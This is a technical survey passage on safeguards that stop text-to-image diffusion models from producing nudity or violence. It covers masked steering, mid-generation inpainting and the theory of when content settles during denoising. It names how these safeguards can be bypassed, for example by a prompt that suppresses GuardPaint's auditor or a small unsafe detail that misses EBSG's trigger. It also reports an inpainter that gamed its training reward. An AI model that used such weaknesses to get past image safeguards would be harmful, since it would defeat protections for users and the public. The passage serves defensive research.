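Kil and colleagues object to describing a broad category of harm with a single embedding, because a category such as "sexual content" covers bare skin, sexual acts and suggestive poses, which look different, appear in different places and need different corrections. Their method, Example-Based Spatial Guidance (EBSG), uses an editable "pack" that divides each category into families. The nudity pack has four families: naked body, sexual act, exposed body parts and suggestive pose. Each family holds a few harmful keywords, matching example images and safe counterparts. For example, "naked body" is paired with "clothed body", and "sexual act" with "warm hug".

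The sampler first decides when to act. At each step it computes two directions, the push from the user's prompt and the push from a general description of the harm:

$$d_c = \epsilon(z_t, c) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing), \qquad d_h = \epsilon(z_t, h) - \epsilon(z_t, \varnothing)$$

It then takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the latent had only two numbers, with $d_c = (0.10, 0)$ and $d_h = (0.04, 0.03)$. The cosine would be 0.004 / (0.10 × 0.05) = 0.8. The threshold for nudity is 0.6, so the safeguard would switch on and stay on until the picture is finished. Doubling either push would leave the cosine unchanged, because the cosine depends only on direction.

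The method computes one cosine over the whole latent for each picture, so the trigger is its least local part. A small unsafe detail in a large harmless scene may not change the cosine enough to activate the trigger.

Next the sampler looks for the region with two probes. The text probe feeds a family's keywords through the cross-attention layers and records which image positions respond. The image probe does the same with the average embedding of the family's example images, inserted into an otherwise empty prompt. This embedding contains no information about position, but each image position produces its own query and so responds more or less strongly, and these differences form the map. Kil and colleagues added the image probe for prompts that avoid explicit words, such as "a dark exchange in an alley" for a drug deal.

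The sampler rescales each map so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1, and then sharpens it:

$$M(i,j) = \sigma\big(10\,(A(i,j) - \beta)\big)$$

where $A(i,j)$ is the rescaled attention at a position and $\beta$ is a threshold. After a slight blur, it takes the larger of the text and image values for each family. Families can overlap, so a winner-take-all rule gives each position to the family with the highest value there and sets the others to zero.

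The sampler repeats this assignment as the picture develops, so one region can receive different corrections in turn. Kil and colleagues tested a prompt that asked for both nudity and blood, and tracked the positions that matched both concepts at the start. The sampler assigned 96.6 percent of these positions to families for sexual content at the first step, but by step 20 it assigned 72.1 percent to families for violence.

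Finally, the sampler steers each position away from its family's harmful keywords and towards their safe counterparts:

$$\hat{\epsilon}_{\text{safe}} = \hat{\epsilon} + s \sum_f M_f \odot [\epsilon(z_t, \text{safe}_f) - \epsilon(z_t, \text{harm}_f)]$$

The strength $s$ is 20 for nudity. For example, in a cell where the ordinary guided prediction is 0.95, "clothed body" might predict 0.21 and "naked body" 0.24. With a mask value of 0.98, the correction is 20 × 0.98 × (0.21 − 0.24) = −0.59, which lowers the prediction to 0.36. Safe Latent Diffusion only steers away from harmful content, while this method also steers toward a safe concept that depends on what it detects in that part of the image.

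Kil and colleagues acknowledge that their mask gives the background a "small positive weight", but their settings for nudity make that weight fairly large. With $\beta$ at 0.10, a position with the lowest attention gets a weight of $\sigma(-1)$, or 0.27, and one with half the peak attention gets 0.98. The safeguard therefore applies at least a quarter of its full strength almost everywhere. Its effect on a patch of sky may still be slight, because "clothed body" and "naked body" should lead to nearly the same prediction there. Much of the method's locality may come from the similarity of these predictions rather than from the mask.

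The rescaling also means that some position always scores 1, even in a picture with nothing unsafe in it, so the mask is never empty. Only the trigger can prevent the sampler from correcting a harmless picture.

This takes about 11 runs of the network per step, compared with 2 for ordinary guidance. One run is for the prompt, one for the empty prompt, one for the trigger, and eight for the harmful and safe sides of four families. An operator can recover the time by taking fewer steps. A fast setting took 1.04 times as long as the unguarded model and reached an average safety rate of 60.8 percent across seven categories of harm, compared with 73.6 percent for the full version. TRCE, which edits the weights beforehand and adds no sampling time, reached 64.8 percent.

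### Results on nudity

Kil and colleagues tested the method on four sets of prompts designed to get nudity past a safeguard. Their safety rate is the share of images that a vision-language model judged to be on topic and free of a full violation. The FID column compares each method's images for everyday captions with the unguarded model's, so a lower score means less change. SDD is a fine-tuning method. SAFREE removes unsafe meaning from the prompt's tokens during sampling, and SGF adds a guidance term to SAFREE.

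| Method | UnlearnDiff (142 prompts) | Ring-A-Bell (79) | MMA-Diffusion (1,000) | P4DN (151) | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 64.1% | 45.6% | 35.9% | 25.2% | – |
| ESD | 85.9% | 78.5% | 71.1% | 64.9% | 4.91 |
| SDD | 90.8% | 88.6% | 81.3% | 72.2% | 4.73 |
| UCE | 82.4% | 46.8% | 34.5% | 33.8% | 11.45 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 87.3% | 57.0% | 49.0% | 67.5% | 18.46 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 92.3% | 84.8% | 77.6% | 70.2% | 7.83 |
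| EBSG | 97.2% | 96.2% | 84.2% | 97.4% | 6.31 |

EBSG has the highest rate on every set. Its lead over SDD is 25 points on P4DN but only 3 on MMA-Diffusion, by far the largest set, where 15.4 percent of EBSG's images were still full violations. Three repeated runs on the smaller sets gave averages between 95.1 and 96.9 percent, so the result isn't due to lucky random starts.

On harmless captions, the two fine-tuned models, ESD and SDD, changed the pictures less than EBSG did, which counts against the idea that local methods alter harmless pictures less. If EBSG's trigger had never fired on these captions, its pictures would have matched the unguarded ones and its FID would have been zero. Its FID was 6.31, so the trigger does fire on some harmless captions, and the loose mask then lets the correction reach much of the picture.

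The ranking also depends on the judge. When Kil and colleagues ran NudeNet on the same images, it flagged 42.5 percent of EBSG's pictures on MMA-Diffusion and 12.5 percent of those from SAFREE with SGF. NudeNet doesn't flag pictures that have collapsed into noise, but only 3.8 percent of the SGF pictures were off topic, so collapse can't explain much of the gap. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that such disagreements don't show which judge is right. EBSG appears to greatly reduce explicit nudity, but its lead over the next-best method is less certain.

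### What the mask contributes

Kil and colleagues removed parts of EBSG one at a time and measured the average safety rate on I2P, using 60 prompts for each of seven categories. The full method scored 73.6 percent. The rate fell to 63.8 percent without the trigger, which meant steering ran at every step. It fell to 65.7 percent without the text probe, 65.0 percent without the image probe, and 67.6 percent when a single pooled description replaced the families. On the sexual prompts, no removal changed the rate by more than one image in 60, so the drops in the average came almost entirely from the other categories.

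Removing the trigger also lowered the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.255 to 0.240, compared with 0.265 for the unguarded model. Kil and colleagues blame over-intervention, which explains the lower CLIP score better than it explains why full violations rose from 12.1 to 18.3 percent when the safeguard was on for longer. The cut-down versions also kept settings chosen for the full method, which puts them at some disadvantage. Tuning matters, since the full method's average fell to 66.0 percent when all seven categories shared one set of settings. The wording of the pack matters less. Bare family labels gave 71.0 percent, and unedited keyword pairs written by a language model gave 69.8 percent.

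Each of these runs still uses a mask, because when one probe is removed, the other still produces a map. The comparison therefore shows that two probes find harm better than one, but it doesn't measure what EBSG gains from limiting the correction to a region. Measuring that would take a run with every mask value set to 1 and everything else unchanged.

The appendices don't contain that run either. In one, Kil and colleagues varied the steering strength on sexual prompts, and the safety rate stayed at 96.7 percent or above for strengths from 10 to 100. They caution that these results don't isolate the mask's effect.

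Another appendix comes closer, apparently by accident. It replaces winner-take-all with a softer rule that weights each family by its share of the total score at a position. These shares add up to 1 even where the total is low, so the formula as printed steers every position at full strength and uses the scores only to choose the direction. With all seven categories switched on, the soft rule scored 73.3 percent and winner-take-all 73.1 percent. If the code follows the formula, removing the spatial limit made almost no difference to safety. A mask ought to help with picture quality, but the appendix doesn't report it for this run.

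In the cleanest test, Zhang and colleagues applied the suppression from SafeCtrl's trained module to the whole image instead of the masked region. NudeNet detections on I2P fell slightly, from 55 to 48, but FID on the same prompts rose from 12.14 to 20.69 and the CLIP score dropped from 31.54 to 30.53. Limiting suppression to the masked region therefore kept the images much closer to what the user would otherwise have received.

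GLoCE shows the same pattern. When Lee and colleagues removed the gate, recognition of the erased celebrity fell from 1.2 to 0.7 percent, while recognition of the companion fell from 95.2 to 74.8 percent.

In Detect-and-Guide, by contrast, masking seems to improve safety as well, but the gain could easily come from stronger guidance. Adding the method to the Strong preset of Safe Latent Diffusion raised the removal rate from 81 to 98 percent and lowered FID against the unguarded pictures from 41.14 to 28.04. However, the method adds the two strength factors and an earlier start as well as the mask, and removing the attention factor alone lowered the removal rate by 38 points in another version. On the evidence so far, a mask's direct benefit is to the rest of the picture, though it may improve safety indirectly by letting an operator apply stronger guidance inside the region than would be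 tolerable across the whole picture.

### Why a masked change still spreads

In the 4 by 4 example, the blend left the background unchanged at 2, but the next layer can alter it. Suppose this layer uses self-attention, and the top-left position, where the mask was 0, draws 80 percent of its new value from itself and 5 percent from each of the four positions where the mask was 1. Its new value would be 3.2 without the safeguard (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8) and 2.2 with it (0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3), a drop of almost a third.

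A U-Net repeats this mixing many times in one run, so a blend inside the network, as in SafeCtrl or GLoCE, can affect the noise prediction anywhere in the picture.

EBSG and Detect-and-Guide change the noise prediction after the network has computed it. In that step, a cell with a mask value of exactly zero gets the same update as it would without the safeguard. The correction starts to spread to such cells at the next step, when the network reads the altered latent. In a 50-step run, an early correction can spread over dozens of later steps. A late correction has few steps left in which to spread, but the unsafe content may be hard to change by then.

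Some changes outside the unsafe region are useful. If a safeguard adds clothes to a nude bather, the reflection in the water and the shadow on the rock should change too, and a strictly confined edit would leave them showing the original figure. But a correction that is too strong can change too much of the scene. Kil and colleagues warn that at high strengths, the image for a prompt about a nude woman on a sunny beach may drift towards a generic clothed person on a beach, losing details of the composition unrelated to nudity.

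An operator who needs the area outside the mask to stay fixed has to restore it from a saved copy, as some repainting methods do. To measure how much a safeguard changes that area, researchers could generate each picture with and without the safeguard from the same random start and compare only the pixels outside the mask. FID and CLIP score can't measure this because they rate whole pictures.

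## Can generation be paused to inspect the image and repaint the unsafe part?

Inpainting regenerates a masked part of an image so that it fits the rest. Using it for safety usually requires two models in addition to the generator, a detector that marks the unsafe region in a decoded image and an inpainter that replaces the contents of that region. Masked steering mostly takes both the mask and the correction from the generator's own attention maps and noise predictions. A separate detector can catch content that isn't mentioned in the prompt, and an operator can replace the detector without changing the generator. However, the detector can miss unsafe content or mark the wrong region, the new patch may not match its surroundings, and running the extra models takes time.

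### Early work on finished images

Park, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Localization and Manipulation of Immoral Visual Cues for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, repaired images after Stable Diffusion had finished them. They had no large set of images labelled as immoral, so they trained their detector on text. It relies on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions as vectors in one shared space. They trained a small classifier on CLIP's vectors for more than 13,000 labelled sentences, such as "I punched my friend", and then applied it to the vectors of images.

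To find the responsible region, the method covers random parts of the picture and reruns the detector many times. Each position's score is the average of the detector's scores for the pictures in which that position is visible. Suppose the detector gives a shooting scene 0.9 when the gun is visible and 0.2 when it isn't, and each mask leaves each area visible half the time. The gun's own area averages 0.9. A patch of sky averages 0.55, because the gun is also visible in half of the pictures that show the patch. A threshold set by the user then separates the gun from the sky.

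Park and colleagues blurred the marked region or filled it with an off-the-shelf inpainting model. In their examples, a telescope replaced a gun and an ice cream replaced a child's cigarette. They also tried redrawing the whole picture, either with an extra word in the prompt ("water" before "gun") or from a caption. A model trained mostly on harmless photographs wrote the captions, and it described a shooting as a man holding a black dog.

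A group of 178 people rated the pictures for immorality. All three kinds of repair lowered the ratings, inpainting the most. The ratings don't show whether the repaired pictures still matched the request. The detector's F-score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.82 on two of the four test sets but only 0.62 on a set of morally charged photographs.

### GuardPaint

Dhoot, Dhiman and colleagues (2026), in *GuardPaint*, moved the repair inside the denoising process. They leave the generator's weights alone and pause it at chosen steps near the end. At each pause the system does the following:

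1. The decoder turns the current latent into a picture.
2. An auditor, an image classifier that also takes in the prompt and the step number, labels the picture as safe, nudity or violence and estimates the probability of a violation. If the label is safe and the probability is below 0.40, denoising continues.
3. Otherwise, the system enlarges the auditor's 7 by 7 heat map to 512 by 512, keeps the positions above the 85th percentile as a mask, and softens the edges.
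4. A small network proposes five combinations of settings, including the guidance scale, the widening of the mask and the random seed. An inpainter draws one candidate repair with each.
5. The auditor scores the candidates, and the system looks for one that improves safety and passes tests of quality and faithfulness to the prompt.
6. If there is one, the system writes it into the latent and denoising resumes. If there is none, denoising resumes from the unrepaired latent.

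The rule for ranking candidate $i$ is

$$u_i = \max(0,\; S_i - S_0 - 0.01)\cdot \mathbf{1}[P_i \ge \tau_P]\cdot \mathbf{1}[F_i \ge \tau_F]\cdot B_i$$

Here $S_i$ is the candidate's safety score and $S_0$ is the unrepaired picture's. $P_i$ is visual quality and $F_i$ is faithfulness to the prompt. Each bracketed test equals 1 if the candidate reaches the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. $B_i$ is a weight between 0 and 1, which Dhoot and colleagues define in one place as confidence that the unsafe content is gone and in another as smoothness at the edge of the patch. The candidate with the highest $u_i$ is selected, provided that $u_i$ is above zero.

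For example, suppose the original scores 0.30 for safety, and the thresholds are 0.60 for quality and 0.50 for faithfulness. Candidate A scores 0.95 for safety but only 0.55 for quality, so its $u$ is 0. Candidates B and C meet both thresholds. B scores 0.70 for safety and has a weight of 0.8, so its $u$ is 0.39 × 0.8 = 0.31. C scores 0.60 for safety and has a weight of 0.9, so its $u$ is 0.29 × 0.9 = 0.26. B is selected because it has the highest $u$, although A scores much higher for safety.

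Dhoot and colleagues fine-tuned their inpainter from the Stable Diffusion 1.5 inpainting model. They first trained it on about 2,000 unsafe images paired with safe repairs, always giving it the original unsafe prompt because that is what it receives in use. In a second stage, they rewarded it for reconstructing safe images better, and unsafe images worse, than a frozen copy does. Early versions met this kind of objective by filling the mask with uniform blue or, once a penalty discouraged that, by smudging the body. The model drew clothes instead only after the team penalized large distortions more heavily.

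### Seams

The accepted repair is a noise-free image, but the latent at that point still contains noise, so the system can't simply paste the repair into it. Dhoot and colleagues tried four methods of combining them on the U-Net models. One added fresh noise to the repair, but this didn't match the noise outside the mask, and the network turned the boundary into a visible edge. Another blended in the noise-free repair directly, which produced flat, oversaturated patches. A third ran denoising backwards from the repair to find matching noise, but it used the original prompt, which pulled the region back towards the unsafe content.

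The team chose null-text inversion, which adjusts the embedding of the empty prompt over ten optimization steps until the network's own prediction reproduces the repair. This method doesn't work with Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux.1, which follow a different noise schedule. For these models, the system adds fresh noise or, near the end of generation, blends the repair in directly, much like two of the methods the team had rejected for the older models. If the system pauses them too early, they partly override the repair and leave a blurred region.

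The appendix also gives a seam score, $e^{-5d}$, where $d$ is the average perceptual difference between the repaired and unrepaired pictures in a narrow ring around the edge of the mask. A difference of 0.2 lowers the score to 0.37. The score works well when the mask surrounds the whole unsafe object, but if the mask cuts across a nude body, repairs that leave the skin at the edge unchanged score higher.

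### What GuardPaint blocks

The auditor classified 88 percent of held-out test images correctly. Its recall was 0.78 on nudity and 0.89 on violence, so it missed about one nude image in five. These figures may overstate how well the auditor works, because a vision-language model supplied the labels and Dhoot and colleagues removed borderline images before splitting the data into training and test sets. The images also came from public datasets of finished pictures, whereas in use the auditor has to judge unfinished ones.

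They report that attack success fell for every model and set of adversarial prompts they tested. Their results section gives these rates:

| Model | Adversarial prompts | Without GuardPaint | With GuardPaint | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DACA | 8.25% | 1.94% | 76% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SneakyPrompt | 7.00% | 1.79% | 74% |
| SDXL | MMA-Diffusion | 5.25% | 3.92% | 25% |
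| Flux.1-dev | SneakyPrompt | 8.25% | 6.99% | 15% |
| Flux.1-dev | MMA-Diffusion | 4.25% | 2.44% | 43% |

With GuardPaint, three quarters of the previously successful attacks on SDXL still succeed, though Dhoot and colleagues describe the result as "near zero". The improvement is large only on the oldest model, which also supplies the inpainter they use throughout. They took the rates without GuardPaint from an existing benchmark instead of running the unguarded models, so differences in set-up could explain some of the smaller reductions.

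A pause adds little time if the auditor finds nothing. A repair adds 7 to 8 seconds on the U-Net models, most of it spent on the five candidates, and about 20 seconds on Flux.1. In a test with ten adversarial prompts, generation with up to five corrections averaged 32 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 136 seconds on Flux.1.

### The fixed mask and the failed repair

The mask keeps everything above the 85th percentile, so it initially covers about 15 percent of the picture, however large the unsafe part is. In a 512-by-512 image, that is roughly 39,000 pixels. If a nude figure fills half the picture, this initial mask covers at most 30 percent of the figure. For a wound that fills 1 percent of the picture, the mask also includes harmless content making up at least 14 percent of the picture, which the inpainter will redraw.

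The limit isn't absolute, because the system can widen the mask and can repair another region in a second pause. But the network that chooses the settings gets only indirect information about the size of the violation. One of its inputs is the share of the picture that the mask covers, which a percentile rule keeps nearly constant. A threshold on the risk score, closer to what Park and colleagues used, would let the mask grow and shrink with the violation, but the mask could be empty when the auditor's confidence is low.

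The other doubtful choice is to continue with the original picture when no candidate passes, which Dhoot and colleagues present as a guarantee that the safeguard never makes a picture worse. In the example above, if A were the only candidate, the system would reject a repair with a safety score of 0.95 because of its quality and continue with an original that scores 0.30. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, again with ten prompts and up to five corrections, the system accepted a repair in only 62.5 percent of its attempts. A later pause can succeed where an earlier one failed, but if the last one also fails, the user receives the unsafe picture. An operator could prevent this by withholding any picture that the auditor still flags at the end, which the published algorithm doesn't do.

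The same auditor triggers the repair, places the mask and evaluates the result. If it misses a nude figure, no later stage can correct the mistake, and a prompt that suppresses the auditor's score would bypass the whole system.

### When to inspect the picture

GuardPaint starts its audits after 70 to 80 percent of denoising, because earlier pictures are mostly noise. That delay follows partly from what it decodes, which is the noisy latent itself. A safeguard can look earlier by decoding the network's current estimate of the finished latent:

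$$\hat{z}_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}\;\hat{\epsilon}}{\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

The number $\bar{\alpha}_t$ rises from near 0 at the noisy start of generation to 1 at the end. When it is 0.36, a cell with a value of 0.9 and a predicted noise of 0.75 has an estimated noise-free value of (0.9 − 0.8 × 0.75) / 0.6 = 0.5. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this estimate to get a reliable signal of unsafe content partway through generation.

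*Concept Corrector* (Meng, Peng and colleagues, 2025) inspects the estimate of the final image twice, after 10 and after 30 of 50 steps, using a general vision-language model as the detector. If the detector finds nudity, the remaining steps compute cross-attention for a replacement description, "Covered from neck to toe in clothing", rather than using an inpainter. After the first check, the replacement applies only inside a mask taken from the attention maps. After the second, it applies to the whole picture, because fewer steps remain and the change has to be stronger.

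On I2P prompts selected for producing the most explicit pictures, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 61.5 to 4.0 percent. For "shocking" content, the share fell only from 95 to 37 percent. When Meng and colleagues removed the mask after the first check, nudity fell slightly further, to 3.5 percent, but the CLIP score of the corrected pictures fell from 26.5 to 20.9. As with SafeCtrl, the mask mainly protected the rest of the picture.

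They also tested a single check at different points in generation. A check at the very start left nudity in 58 percent of the pictures, compared with 12 percent for a check after 10 steps, 22 percent after 20, 40 percent after 30 and 53.5 percent after 40. The check at the start fails because the picture is still noise. Detection is nearly perfect after the midpoint, but late checks fail because too few steps remain to change what the detector finds. *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems* (2025) describes the same limit for late changes to the prompt.

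This limit affects repainting less, because an inpainter redraws the masked region in a separate denoising run. The new content still has to fit the surrounding image.

A safeguard can also end generation instead of repainting the unsafe part. The detector in *FlowGuard* (2026) does this as soon as it finds unsafe content, as does the one in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard* (2026), which leaves accepted pictures unchanged. Stopping needs no mask and avoids computing the remaining steps, but a false alarm leaves the user with no picture, whereas a repair would have redrawn only part of it.

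### Repairing the finished picture

*REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) edits the finished picture, so it also works with a generator whose internals the operator can't access. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main tests, lists each forbidden item with a description, a safe replacement and a bounding box. A separate image editor based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 then makes the replacements. The editor draws its own mask from attention, and this mask can extend from a nude woman onto a clothed man beside her, so *REVISION* keeps only the part of the mask inside the box.

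They measured the change outside the box with LPIPS, a score of how different two pictures look. In scenes with several people or objects, the box reduced the change from 0.166 to 0.058. For pictures of a single nude figure, it made almost no difference (0.019 against 0.021). The measure favours the method because the box blocks edits in the area being compared, and it doesn't count changes to harmless content inside the box.

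Singh and colleagues report that the average NudeNet score fell from 70.51 to 0 in the pictures the system edited, but its detector flagged only 59.3 percent of the pictures generated from nudity prompts. Some of the others showed clothed people, and the detector was probably right to pass them. Across all categories it flagged 88.4 percent. In a study with 35 students, forbidden content was recognizable in 96 percent of judgments before editing and 10 percent after, or 15 percent if generic answers such as "superhero" count as recognition. Detection takes about 7 seconds and each edit another 1 to 2.

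They treat damage to harmless content as both a security problem and a quality problem. A user could deliberately place something harmless beside something forbidden so that the safeguard visibly spoils the harmless part, and the request would look like ordinary use.

### A correction at every step

*Beyond the Safety Tax* (Meng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SafePatch, which works without pausing generation. SafePatch is a trained copy of the encoder half of the U-Net. It runs beside the frozen model and adds a correction to that model's noise prediction at every step. It takes a safety instruction, such as "Add clothes to the person", and uses cross-attention to turn it into a spatial map of where the correction belongs.

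For unsafe prompts, each training example combines the prompt, an instruction and a safe image that shows everything in the prompt except the unsafe part. If the noise added to one cell of the safe image is 0.40 and the frozen model predicts 0.55, the module learns to add −0.15. The module also trains on ordinary captioned photographs, so that it learns to add almost nothing when the prompt is harmless.

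On I2P, SafePatch reduced the share of unsafe images from 27 to 7 percent. It did best on shocking content (from 37 to 8 percent) and worst on hate (from 23 to 12). Meng, Dong and colleagues report around 20 percent for the competing defences, but their table lists 12 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 11 for SafeGen, a fine-tuning method. Image quality for everyday captions was about the same as the unguarded model's (FID of 24.90 against 25.22).

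SafePatch also worked fairly well against adversarial prompts. On Ring-A-Bell, the share of unsafe images fell from 81 to 6 percent for nudity and from 96 to 24 percent for violence. On SneakyPrompt it fell from 55 to 9 percent, though Safe Latent Diffusion did better, at 3 percent. SafePatch runs an extra network at every step and needs separate training for each generator. The experiments vary the amount and length of training but don't test SafePatch without the spatial map, so they don't show how much of the result depends on acting locally.

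### Harm that the surroundings imply

Some pictures are harmful because of how their parts combine. In a picture of a child smoking, neither the child nor the cigarette need be objectionable alone. Suppose a detector like the one from Park and colleagues scores the picture 0.9 when both are visible and 0.1 otherwise. If random masks leave each area visible half the time, the score averages 0.5 when the child is visible, 0.5 when the cigarette is visible, and 0.3 when a given part of the background is visible. The map therefore marks the child and the cigarette equally and provides no basis for repainting the cigarette instead of the child.

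A repair can also remove an unsafe object but leave the rest of the scene unchanged. For example, replacing a gun with a telescope doesn't change the frightened faces around it. GuardPaint's auditor has no category for such cases. Dhoot and colleagues acknowledge that it would also miss racist stereotypes and other discriminatory imagery, however severe.

For harm of this kind, an editor that can change the whole picture may work better. *SafeEditor* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one multimodal model to write an assessment of a finished picture, redraw it without a mask, and repeat until it accepts the result. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of safe pictures rose from 85.3 to 94.4 percent, while the CLIP score fell from 33.6 to 32.6. PromptGuard, which intervenes through the prompt, reached 96.9 percent, but its CLIP score was only 25.1.

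SafeEditor also had a false positive rate of 0.35 percent on I2P, compared with 17 and 38 percent for two filters that block finished pictures. The comparison is uneven because the team counted a false positive for SafeEditor only if it still rejected a safe picture after three rounds of editing. A safe picture that it redrew unnecessarily and then accepted didn't count.

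## At which denoising steps is unsafe content decided?

The late checks in Concept Corrector showed that a correction can come too late to change the picture. To time corrections better, a developer needs to know when unsafe content becomes fixed during sampling, and whether that happens suddenly or gradually.

Diffusion models generally determine the layout and subject of a picture early and its texture late. Beyler and Bach (2026) explain this order in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*. In natural images, large-scale patterns are strong and fine detail is weak, while random noise is equally strong at every scale. As noise increases, it hides the detail first and the broad shapes last, so a model that removes noise recovers the broad shapes first.

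Unsafe content can be decided very early in denoising. In an example from *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Stable Diffusion received the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" for the first step only and "A dog is on the grass" for the rest, yet the finished picture still contained blood. A single example can't show how often this happens.

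### Adding noise and removing it again

To test when a feature settles, researchers can add noise to a finished picture up to a chosen level, let the model denoise it, and check whether the feature is still there. If the feature nearly always survives, the noisy picture still determines it, so generation has settled the feature by the time it reaches that noise level. Repeating the test at many noise levels shows at which levels the feature is lost.

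In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) ran this experiment on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Their model was not given a class to generate. They fed each original and its regenerated version to an image-recognition network and compared the network's internal activations. The network's first layers respond to edges and textures, and its last layers identify the class.

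With a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes. About halfway through the noising process, similarity in the last layer dropped sharply, meaning the regenerated picture usually showed a different subject. Similarity in the first layers changed smoothly throughout, and beyond the halfway point it was higher than in the other layers, because the new subject contained pieces of the original. A dog became a jaguar with the dog's paws and ears, and the armrests of a sofa took the shape of a car's headlights.

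These surviving features complicate the rule that a picture's subject settles early and its textures late. A safeguard that changes the subject may leave some low-level features in place, such as the blood in the picture of the dog. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) predicts on theoretical grounds that changes become linked over longer and longer distances as the noise approaches the level where the class flips.

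### The theory of critical windows

*Critical windows* (Li and Chen, 2024) gave rigorous bounds on when such transitions happen, but only for data made up of fairly simple clusters. *Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) removed that restriction with a much shorter proof. The proof also covers text models, where cutting off the end of a text takes the place of adding noise.

The theory measures how different two collections of pictures are by their total variation distance:

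$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\int |p(x)-q(x)|\,dx$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the probability densities of the two collections. The distance is 0 if the collections are identical and 1 if they never overlap. It equals the largest difference between an event's probability under $P$ and its probability under $Q$. Suppose someone picks one of the two collections at random and draws a picture from it. An ideal judge would correctly identify the collection 55 percent of the time at a distance of 0.1 and 99.5 percent at 0.99.

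Now take a group of pictures $B$ and a smaller group $A$ inside it. For example, $B$ could be all pictures with a person in them and $A$ those in which the person is nude. Write $p_t^A$ for the distribution of pictures from $A$ after noise has acted on them for a time $t$. Larger values of $t$ mean more noise, and so an earlier point in generation. For a small error $\epsilon$, Li and colleagues define

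$$T_{\text{start}} = \sup\{t : \mathrm{TV}(p_t^{B}, p_t^{\text{outside } B}) \ge 1-\epsilon^2\}$$

$$T_{\text{end}} = \inf\{t : \mathrm{TV}(p_t^{A}, p_t^{B}) \le \epsilon\}$$

$T_{\text{start}}$ is the highest noise level at which pictures with a person can still be distinguished from pictures without one. $T_{\text{end}}$ is the lowest noise level at which nude figures can no longer be distinguished from people in general. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it reaches $T_{\text{start}}$ first.

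The theorem concerns noise times between the two. Take a picture from $A$, add noise for a time $t$ with $T_{\text{end}} \le t \le T_{\text{start}}$, and denoise it. The distribution of the results, $p^{A,t}$, satisfies

$$\mathrm{TV}(p^{A,t},\, p^{B}) \le \epsilon\left(1 + \frac{\max(1, W)}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $W$ is the share of all pictures that lie outside $B$ divided by the share inside it. In words, the new picture will almost certainly show a person, but whether that person is nude is open again. At these noise times the sampler has settled on a person and has not yet settled on nudity.

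The proof splits the distance into two parts. The first part compares starting from $A$ with starting from $B$. After enough noise the two are within $\epsilon$, and running the same denoising process on both can't increase that distance. The second part compares the real model, which can produce anything, with a hypothetical one that can produce only pictures from $B$. These models differ only to the extent that a noisy picture from $B$ could be mistaken for one from outside $B$. Such mistakes are rare because the distance between those two groups is at least $1-\epsilon^2$, and they contribute at most $\epsilon\max(1,W)/\sqrt{2}$.

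Li and colleagues define a critical window as the period of denoising in which the sampler goes from $B$ to $A$. The window opens when nude figures first become distinct from people in general and closes when they are distinct from everything else. An image can pass through several windows in turn as the sampler narrows the possibilities from broad groups to specific ones.

### A case with two modes

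The simplest example has only two modes, or clusters of outputs. Call them safe and unsafe, and let each be a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) with a spread of 1 in every direction. Their centres are at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. After a noise time $t$, each centre has shrunk towards zero by a factor of $e^{-t}$, while fresh noise keeps the spread at 1. The published bounds on the window are

$$T_{\text{before}} = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert + \ln 2 + \ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}, \qquad T_{\text{after}} = \ln\lVert\mu\rVert - \ln\ln\tfrac{1}{2\epsilon^2}$$

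With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a mean of length 10, $T_{\text{before}}$ is 2.30 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 5.30 and $T_{\text{after}}$ is 2.30 − 1.36 = 0.94. The mode is still undecided above 5.30 and is settled below 0.94. If the mean has length 100, both times rise by $\ln 10$, or 2.3, so the window runs from 3.24 to 7.60. Its width remains 4.36 because the length cancels when one time is subtracted from the other.

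These bounds are loose. For two Gaussians, calculating the distances exactly narrows the window for a mean of length 10 to noise times between 1.36 and 3.68. If both modes are equally common, an image noised to time 1.36 returns to its own mode 99 percent of the time. This falls to 78 percent at 2.30 and 53 percent at 3.68, which is close to chance. Even in this ideal case, the decision is gradual.

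The dependence on length suggests that unsafe content settles earlier when it fills more of the picture. Suppose that unsafe content changes every number it affects in the latent by the same amount. Its length then grows with the square root of how many numbers it affects, so content that fills the picture has ten times the length of content that fills 1 percent of it. By this reasoning, a scene covered in blood would settle 2.3 units of noise time before a small wound. A safeguard would have to act earlier against the bloody scene and could act later against the wound.

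### Where the theorem stops helping

If $T_{\text{end}}$ is larger than $T_{\text{start}}$, the theorem applies to no noise time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Li and Chen point out that a group's members need to be closer to each other than to outsiders. Unsafe images may well fail this condition, because a picture of a nude bather has more in common with one of a clothed bather in the same spring than with one of a shooting in a car park. Enough noise to make the nude bather indistinguishable from unsafe pictures in general will already have made her indistinguishable from the clothed bather.

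The theory also assumes that outputs divide into classes. Any division is allowed, but it is useful only if the classes barely overlap. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, an ideal judge of finished pictures would have to tell safe from unsafe 99.5 percent of the time. If enough pictures are borderline, the test fails even at a noise time of zero.

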